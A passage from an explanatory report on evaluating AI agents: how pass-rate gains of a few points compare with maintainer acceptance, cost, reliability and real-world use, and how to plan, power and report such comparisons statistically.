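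After the correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. It varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

A constant gap would not affect comparisons between models, but this one was not constant. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time:

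| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, by tests | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizons are rough, and METR considers only the overall gap between the two columns reliable. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches, citing poor code quality in many of the new passes. Sonnet 4.5 passed on about as many tasks as Opus 4, but its code was better. A gain of a few points can therefore overstate or understate the improvement a user would notice.

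The study is weaker evidence about progress over time. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The review was also not fully realistic. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use and might have recognised some of the human patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark, one scaffold and no models from 2026.

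A maintainer's decision is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 proposed changes in which the author's relationship with the project affected acceptance more than the presence of tests did. METR's blind review reduces that problem. But *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

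METR suspects that similar gaps exist on other benchmarks, such as GDPval-AA, where agents produce professional documents. The gap is probably much smaller on GAIA, because its short factual answers are either right or wrong and a user has little else to object to.

### Cost, time and quality at the same score

Agents with equal scores can differ greatly in cost. Dong and colleagues could not tell the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 apart by score. Six of the ten had records of token use, and their median tokens per attempt differed 7.3-fold. For the four with list prices, the median cost per attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of these four used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task.

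If agent A costs *c*(A) per attempt and completes a share *p*(A) of tasks, then switching to B costs

(*c*(B) − *c*(A)) / (*p*(B) − *p*(A))

for each additional completed task. With costs of $0.44 and $2.47 and success rates of 70% and 73%, this comes to about $68. That is a reasonable price if each failure costs an engineer an hour, but not if the task is to reset a password.

The highest-scoring model can also be slow and expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model at its maximum effort setting ranks first of 74 on the company's Intelligence Index and last of 73 on cost. Each index task takes it 44.1 minutes, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models, and costs $26.54.

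An average gain of a few points may make no difference to one customer and a large difference to another, depending on their tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Fable 5.2 no better than the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but well worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one user's opinion, but the benchmark results show a similar pattern. The gains over Opus 5.5 are minimal on some tests and large on others, such as the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects.

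Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity such as running time, to see how much difference in quality pass-or-fail scores miss. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed equally often. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all their attempts passed, but Opus typically made the program 10.9 times faster and the other two only 1.3 times. With three attempts per task, this is good evidence about that task but weak evidence about which model is better overall.

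### Reliability on GAIA

Some users need an agent that gives the same result every time, copes with unclear instructions and can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton group behind HAL measured these qualities in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on GAIA's 165 validation questions, then repeated the test with reworded questions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers, and combined the results into a reliability score from 0 to 1.

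Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but reliability hardly improved on GAIA and improved moderately on τ-bench, where the tasks are more structured. On Princeton's results page for GAIA, *Benchmark*, the most accurate agent (79.2%) ranks third for reliability. An agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same reliability score, 0.82, as one with 76.2%.

A weak agent can score high on reliability without being useful, because consistent failure also raises the score. One component, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. It equals 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails. The most accurate agent and the least accurate one (12.9%) both score 0.84, which implies a variance between attempts of about 0.05. Subtracting this variance from an agent's accuracy gives the probability that two attempts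 at the same task both succeed. After completing a task once, the most accurate agent will succeed again about 94% of the time, compared with only about 61% for the least accurate.

The separate measures are more useful than the total. Two of the agents have accuracies of 76.2% and 73.3%, a difference of 2.9 points. When the questions contained typos, abbreviations and other informal wording, the first agent kept 86% of its accuracy and the second kept 96%. Their accuracies fell to about 66% and 70%, so the agent with the lower benchmark score did better on questions worded more like real users' requests. With 165 questions, the size of this reversal is uncertain, but it is at least as large as the original lead.

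The most accurate agent was also poor at recognising its own mistakes. When one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, both chosen at random, it was more confident in the right one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent that ranks first in reliability, with an accuracy of 68.5%, scored 80% on the same measure. If an employee has time to check only the answers an agent is least confident in, the less accurate agent could leave fewer errors uncorrected.

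Rabanser and colleagues argue that how much reliability matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. They tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and the equal weighting in their total score is a subjective choice.

### Whether gains carry over to new tasks

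Benchmarks tend to agree on which models are better. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, the rank correlation between two benchmarks averaged 0.79 and was always positive. This suggests that a gain on one benchmark usually reflects something the others also measure. But the benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores, and that half doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

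Even when two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79, a small lead on one is weak evidence of a lead on the other. If scores on both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 points, a model that leads another by 30 points on one benchmark will lead on the other about 97% of the time. A model that leads by 3 points will do so only about 57% of the time. A small lead probably carries over more often between two versions of the same model, which tend to have similar strengths.

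Agent rankings are sometimes less stable than this. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 between six agent benchmarks. It also reports results from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning tasks, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams, but scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. On the execution tasks, the correlation was −0.13 for only 13 teams, with an interval from −0.64 to +0.45, so it shows little on its own.

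In experiments with eight agent benchmarks, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* likewise found that rankings hold up better than absolute scores. A buyer can therefore trust B's lead over A more than the prediction that B will complete 73% of new tasks.

Tests that resemble the work probably predict performance on it better than general tests do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that benchmarks for particular occupations predict scores on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, better than generic benchmarks do. GDPval is itself a benchmark, though, so this result is not evidence about performance in use.

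### Whether gains carry over to users

Companies that deploy agents rarely rely on benchmarks. In the case studies from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams had no benchmark of their own and instead used user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions. Few companies have published both benchmark scores and results from production for the same systems.

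The most direct evidence comes from code review tools. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared tools' scores on a fixed set of 50 code changes with developers' responses to the same tools in more than 500,000 real ones. Precision was the share of a tool's comments that experts judged right in the fixed set, or that developers acted on in the real changes. The two precision rankings of 11 tools had a correlation of 0.69 (interval 0.12 to 0.94). When the score also included the share of problems that a tool found, the correlation was −0.05. One reason for the drop is that experts list every problem they see, while developers fix only the ones they care about.

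Zhang and colleagues also looked at changes over time, which bear more directly on what a gain means. They compared benchmark results from before and after five product updates that had noticeably changed developers' responses. The benchmark score moved in the same direction as those responses in all five cases, and in four the sizes of the two changes agreed to within 3 points. This is encouraging for large changes, but an error of up to 3 points is too large to confirm a gain of 3 points. Most of the team work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

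GitHub Copilot's developers found much weaker links for the suggestions that appear while a programmer types. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, compared benchmark scores with A/B test results for 20 candidate models across two phases of development. In the two phases, scores on one benchmark had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.05 with the number of suggestions users accepted, but 0.84 and 0.60 with the number they dismissed. The benchmark may partly measure how often a model makes suggestions. None of the correlations they present was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about ten experiments per phase, even a fairly strong link could go undetected, and these models are not agents.

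*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were given access to one of 13 models or to none. Each year of model progress reduced the time they needed for a task by about 8%, or two minutes of a 25-minute task. At that rate, a model released three months after another would save about 30 seconds. The quality of the models' own work improved with scale, but the quality of people's work with them did not, which suggests that users stop at a result they consider good enough. Access to AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps and other software. However, the participants used a simple chat window, so the experiment probably understates what current agents can do.

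### When a few points are worth having

A small gain is more credible when it appears on several independent benchmarks. The paired standard error of B's 3-point lead over A was 2.6 points, so that result alone was weak evidence. If B led by 3 points on four such benchmarks, the average lead would have a standard error of 1.3 points and would be statistically significant. This inference holds only if the developer did not choose the four benchmarks after seeing the results. The lead could also come from a shared cause, such as training data that contains material from all four.

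Small gains also add up. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) found that the best models' results on tasks from 44 occupations had improved roughly linearly over time. Four releases that each add 3 points produce a 12-point gain, which a buyer who dismissed each step as noise would miss. But tuning to a benchmark can also accumulate from release to release. Comparing the oldest and newest models on a new test would help separate real improvement from tuning. Meanwhile, a buyer can skip a few releases and switch once the total gain is large.

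Even a small gain can pay for itself at large scale. Suppose a company receives a million support requests a month and pays $5 for a person to handle each one that the agent fails. If a 3-point gain carries over to these requests, the agent resolves 30,000 more of them, which saves $150,000 a month. The company can pay up to 15 cents more per request for the better agent.

This calculation assumes that all failures cost the same. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests on τ-bench, the most common violations involved wrong charges or refunds, which can cost more than passing a request to a person. If the new agent gave one additional wrong refund of $50 in every 333 requests, that would cancel the saving.

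## Planning and reporting a comparison of a few points

A company that could save a lot of money from a 3-point gain may want to test both agents itself, but a short test is unlikely to show whether the gain is real. If agent B is truly 3 points better than agent A, one run of each on 165 tasks will give a statistically significant result only about a fifth of the time. Leads smaller than 5 points are not significant on a test of that size, so any significant lead will overstate the true gain.

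### Decisions before the first run

The evaluators should start with the smallest gain that would change their decision. If B costs 10 cents more per request and each additional success saves $5, B has to be at least 2 points better to pay for itself.

Evaluators then choose the tasks and remove any with known defects before running either agent. Next they fix the scaffold, tools, reasoning effort and machine limits for both agents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend identifying the container by its digest, a code calculated from its contents, because the contents behind an ordinary version tag can change. None of the eight agent benchmark papers they checked gave a digest. For tests of computer use, Dong, Ma and colleagues also fix the operating system image and the application versions. For tasks that need the live web, they recommend dating the tasks and logging the pages the agents retrieve,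 rather than banning network access.

The evaluators should also write down the statistical test, the number of runs and the treatment of crashed attempts. Without a fixed number of runs, they may be tempted to stop as soon as B is significantly ahead. If they check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

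### Runs needed on a fixed set of tasks

Suppose the evaluators only want to know whether B does better than A on these particular tasks. The only random error is then the variation between runs. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between two averages of *R* runs has a standard error of

SE = σ × √(2/*R*)

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, which they call 80% power. For that, the true gain Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ = 2.80 × SE and solving for *R* gives

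*R* = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. At that value, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, or 15 at 95% power, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Across the standard deviations they observed, the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point gain ranges from 2 to 13, so a pilot with the evaluators' own agents is worthwhile.

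The formula treats σ as known. Estimating it from the same few runs adds roughly one run per agent.

### Tasks needed to generalise

If the evaluators want to know whether B is better at similar tasks too, the choice of tasks adds to the error. Miller derives the number of tasks in the same way, but starts from the paired standard error. With one attempt per task, that error depends on *d*, the share of tasks on which the two agents' results differ:

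SE = √((*d* − Δ²) / *N*)

*N* = 2.80² × (*d* − Δ²) / Δ²

A and B disagreed on 19 of 165 tasks, or 11.5%. For a 3-point gain, *N* is 7.84 × (0.115 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,000 tasks.

| True gain | Runs per agent, fixed tasks (σ = 1.5 points) | Tasks, one attempt each (11.5% disagreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | about 9,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | about 2,250 |
| 3 points | 4 | about 1,000 |
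| 5 points | 2 | about 350 |

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 tasks, and so advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, as the example assumes, give 1/12, so the answer should be 727. However, the example also assumes that scores don't vary between attempts. Agents' scores do, which raises the number of tasks needed, so 1,000 is still a reasonable target.

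The two columns of the table describe different agents. On 500 tasks, an agent whose score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs gets a different result on about 22% of tasks from one run to the next. Two such agents would differ from each other on at least that share of tasks, and detecting a 3-point gain between them would take nearly 2,000 tasks.

Few general benchmarks have 1,000 tasks, but a team could pool several. For example, GAIA's validation set, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified have 1,034 tasks between them. The pooled result would measure performance on that mixture, in which nearly half the tasks are programming.

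### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Miller's general formula shows what each additional attempt contributes. With *R* attempts at each of *N* tasks, the variance of the difference between the agents is

(*u* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

Here *W* is the sum of the two agents' variances between attempts at the same task, and *u* measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. *u* matters only when generalising to other tasks.

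*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists costs from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs models in the OpenHands scaffold. One pass through GAIA's 165 validation questions cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $297 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $419 for both. The following table combines these costs with assumed values of 0.030 for *u* and 0.084 for *W*, which are consistent with 11.5% disagreement.

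| Design | Model costs | Detectable gain on these tasks | Detectable gain on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 tasks, 1 run | $419 | 6.3 points | 7.4 points |
| 165 tasks, 5 runs | $2,095 | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 165 tasks, 20 runs | $8,380 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 825 tasks, 1 run | $2,095 | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |

For $2,095, evaluators can run 825 tasks once or 165 tasks five times. The two designs are equally precise for a fixed set of tasks, but running 825 tasks is more precise for similar tasks. With only 165 tasks, the detectable gain on similar tasks stays at or above 3.8 points, however many times each task is run. Evaluators who want to generalise should therefore use every suitable task they have before repeating any. A second attempt on at least some tasks is still useful for estimating *W*.

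The advice changes if someone has to write the additional tasks. If a new task costs *s* to write and check, and one attempt by both agents costs *c*, the most precise design for a given budget has

*R* = √((*W* × *s*) / (*u* × *c*))

attempts per task. One attempt by both agents costs about $2.54 in this example. If a new task costs $100, the best choice is about ten attempts at each task, and if it costs $10, about three.

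The agents do not need equal numbers of runs. A GAIA run with the model the index lists as Claude 5 cost $1,305, nearly 11 times as much as one with GPT-5.5. If both agents' scores vary equally between runs, the best ratio of runs for a given budget is the square root of the cost ratio, or about three runs of GPT-5.5 for each run of Claude 5.

These costs explain why most evaluators run each agent once. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, HAL's team spent roughly $40,000 to run every configuration once. Running each one nine times would have cost about $360,000.

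### Running only tasks of middling difficulty

Tasks that nearly all agents solve or nearly all fail rarely help separate two agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. On GAIA it left 82 of 165 tasks, and the ranking of agents on those tasks correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 to 0.97.

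A random half of GAIA did almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.95 for the filter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 both averaged 0.98. The filter's advantage was larger on τ-bench's airline tasks, where it averaged 0.94 compared with 0.86 for a random half. A random subset also has the advantage that its average score is an unbiased estimate of the full score, although any single subset may be easier or harder than the full benchmark by chance.

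The filter distorts the size of a gain. B's lead grows from 3.0 to 6.1 points if its five extra passes are all among the 82 remaining GAIA questions, and disappears if they are all among the questions left out. A leading new agent risks losing its lead this way because its progress may be mostly on tasks that earlier agents failed. The paper recommends publishing rankings from the reduced test, not its raw scores.

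Even the rankings are unreliable for agents a few points apart. For agents in scaffolds that were not used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods still put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order, and close pairs are the easiest to reverse. The filter also needs results from about five to ten earlier agents and enough tasks in the middle range, and SciCode had only four such tasks out of 65.

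### Stopping attempts early

EarlyEval saves money within each task by stopping attempts early. Shi, Sun and colleagues trained two small classifiers on more than 21,000 recorded attempts by other agents. After every step, one classifier estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed and the other the probability that it will fail, based on signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. If either probability passes a threshold, the software stops the agent and records the predicted result.

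On SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% threshold, this method stopped about 35% of attempts and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of those. It saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens, and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average.

The errors affect some agents more than others. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.2 points in Claude Code, 3.6 in Terminus 2 and 4.6 in OpenHands. Two equally good agents could therefore appear 3.4 points apart. In that test, the software stopped only attempts it predicted would fail, so an agent that would have recovered late lost a pass. On Toolathlon, a tool-use test closer to a general benchmark, the three leading models lost 1.2 to 2.2 points.

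More runs do not remove this bias, because every run uses the same classifiers. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for development and complete runs for published scores. An evaluator who stops attempts early could estimate the bias for each agent by letting a random sample of the attempts flagged for stopping run to completion.

### Running the agents and reading what they did

A short trial can reveal faults before the expensive runs begin. In the trial, an agent that does nothing should fail, a reference solution should pass, and every attempt should receive a verdict.

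The evaluators should then run A and B on each task at about the same time and on identical machines, so that busy servers and changes to websites affect both agents about equally. If A ran in June and B in September, the evaluators could not tell whether a difference in scores came from such changes or from the agents themselves.

It is best to read a sample of trajectories before calculating the scores, so that a disappointing result does not influence the search for faults. Dong, Ma and colleagues suggest deciding first whether a failure comes from the task or its environment, the recorded evidence, the grader or the agent. The reviewer then records the stage and reason for the failure only if it came from the agent.

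Checking a small sample of attempts can't rule out faults common enough to matter when the gain is only a few points. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen attempts and finds nothing wrong, up to 5% of all attempts could still be faulty. With 100 attempts, the limit is 3%. Reviewers should therefore also read every attempt at the tasks where the agents' results differ, without knowing which agent made each one.

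The evaluators calculate the paired interval for the difference and compare it with the smallest gain that matters. If that threshold is 2 points, an interval from 2.5 to 5.5 justifies switching to B, and one from −1 to 1.5 counts against it. An interval from 1 to 5 shows that B is better but not whether it is worth the extra cost.

### What to publish

| Information | What a reader can do with it |
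|---|---|
| Result of every attempt at every task | Recalculate the error, change the weights or leave out suspect tasks |
| Difference between the agents, with its interval | Judge whether chance could explain the gain |
| Scaffold version, tools, reasoning effort and hardware limits | Repeat the test, or decide whether another score is comparable |
| Share of attempts graded, and what happened to the rest | Notice that a grader did not run or that one agent crashed more often |
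| Grader version, with old results graded again | Separate a change in the agent from a change in the grading |
| Known defects, with a score that excludes them | See whether the gain depends on faulty tasks |
| Leak checks and the number of cases for each agent | See whether one agent had more access to the answers |

Results for each task are the most useful item to report, since readers can calculate several of the others from them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends one plain file with a row for each agent and task that gives the outcome, scaffold, model and date. Evaluators already have this information, but many benchmarks publish only totals or scatter the details across nested log files. *ETA* (2026), which tests agents on robotics tasks, adds the order of the attempts, their cost and the reason each one ended, including infrastructure failure. If the tasks are secret,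 evaluators can publish the results under anonymous task numbers.

An interval for the difference is better than two separate intervals, which do not reflect the pairing. Miller suggests a table row with the difference (+3.0 points for A and B), its standard error (2.6 points), the interval (−2 to +8 points) and the correlation between the agents' results (0.69). *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extract facts about fruit-fly genes from research papers, notes that the papers introducing GAIA, OSWorld and WebArena give scores without formal intervals. *FlyAOC* calculates its own intervals by resampling genes, and warns that they do not cover variation between repeated runs. Every published interval needs a similar note about which sources of error it covers.

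### Proposals for standard reports

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template, a file that the scaffold writes automatically after each run, is among the easiest to adopt. Their example changes to two open-source scaffolds take about 30 lines of code each, and every later report takes almost no work. A leaderboard could require the file and group entries that used the same set-up. However, the checking program tests only the format, so it would accept a temperature of 999. The template also has no field for the share of attempts graded, so a complete file would not have exposed the fault that left half of an agent's airline attempts on HAL ungraded.

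Liu proposes four checks for such faults. Evaluators would report the graded share, count only the outermost record of each model call when adding up costs, and label every recorded action with the program that produced it. They would also keep the grader's version fixed and publish any changes in results when they regrade old attempts. The logs already contain most of the necessary data, and Liu needed only a few days to find the HAL and τ²-bench faults. The checks reveal software faults but not badly written tasks.

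Other proposals are for assessing the benchmark itself. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 13 questions about reporting, such as whether the developers give confidence intervals, measure the effect of known flaws, and include results for people and trivial agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a "validity card" stating which conclusions a benchmark supports. If the scaffold makes important decisions, such as when to retry a failed request, the score describes the model and scaffold together. The card required 111 to 196 lines of code for each of three benchmarks, plus a shared core of about 1,000 lines.

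Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, makes the most demanding proposal, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, any requirements in the tests that the task descriptions omit, the precautions against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. It would also include a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings about faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot calculate such a score.

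Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, 4.6 points above GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Readers therefore cannot apply any of the checks in the table above to that gain.

An audit trail takes much more work to produce than an automatic file because people have to examine the tasks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. At half an hour per review, those 1,430 reviews would take about 715 hours. One audit can serve every agent tested on the benchmark, but the maintainers have to repeat some of the work when the tasks change. Publishing the hidden requirements is also risky because future models may learn them in training. Publishing only a list of the faulty tasks would leak less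 and still let readers calculate a second score.

A team comparing two agents usually can't audit a whole benchmark. But it can easily publish the results for each task, the graded share and the settings file, and it can limit human review to the trajectories it reads anyway.
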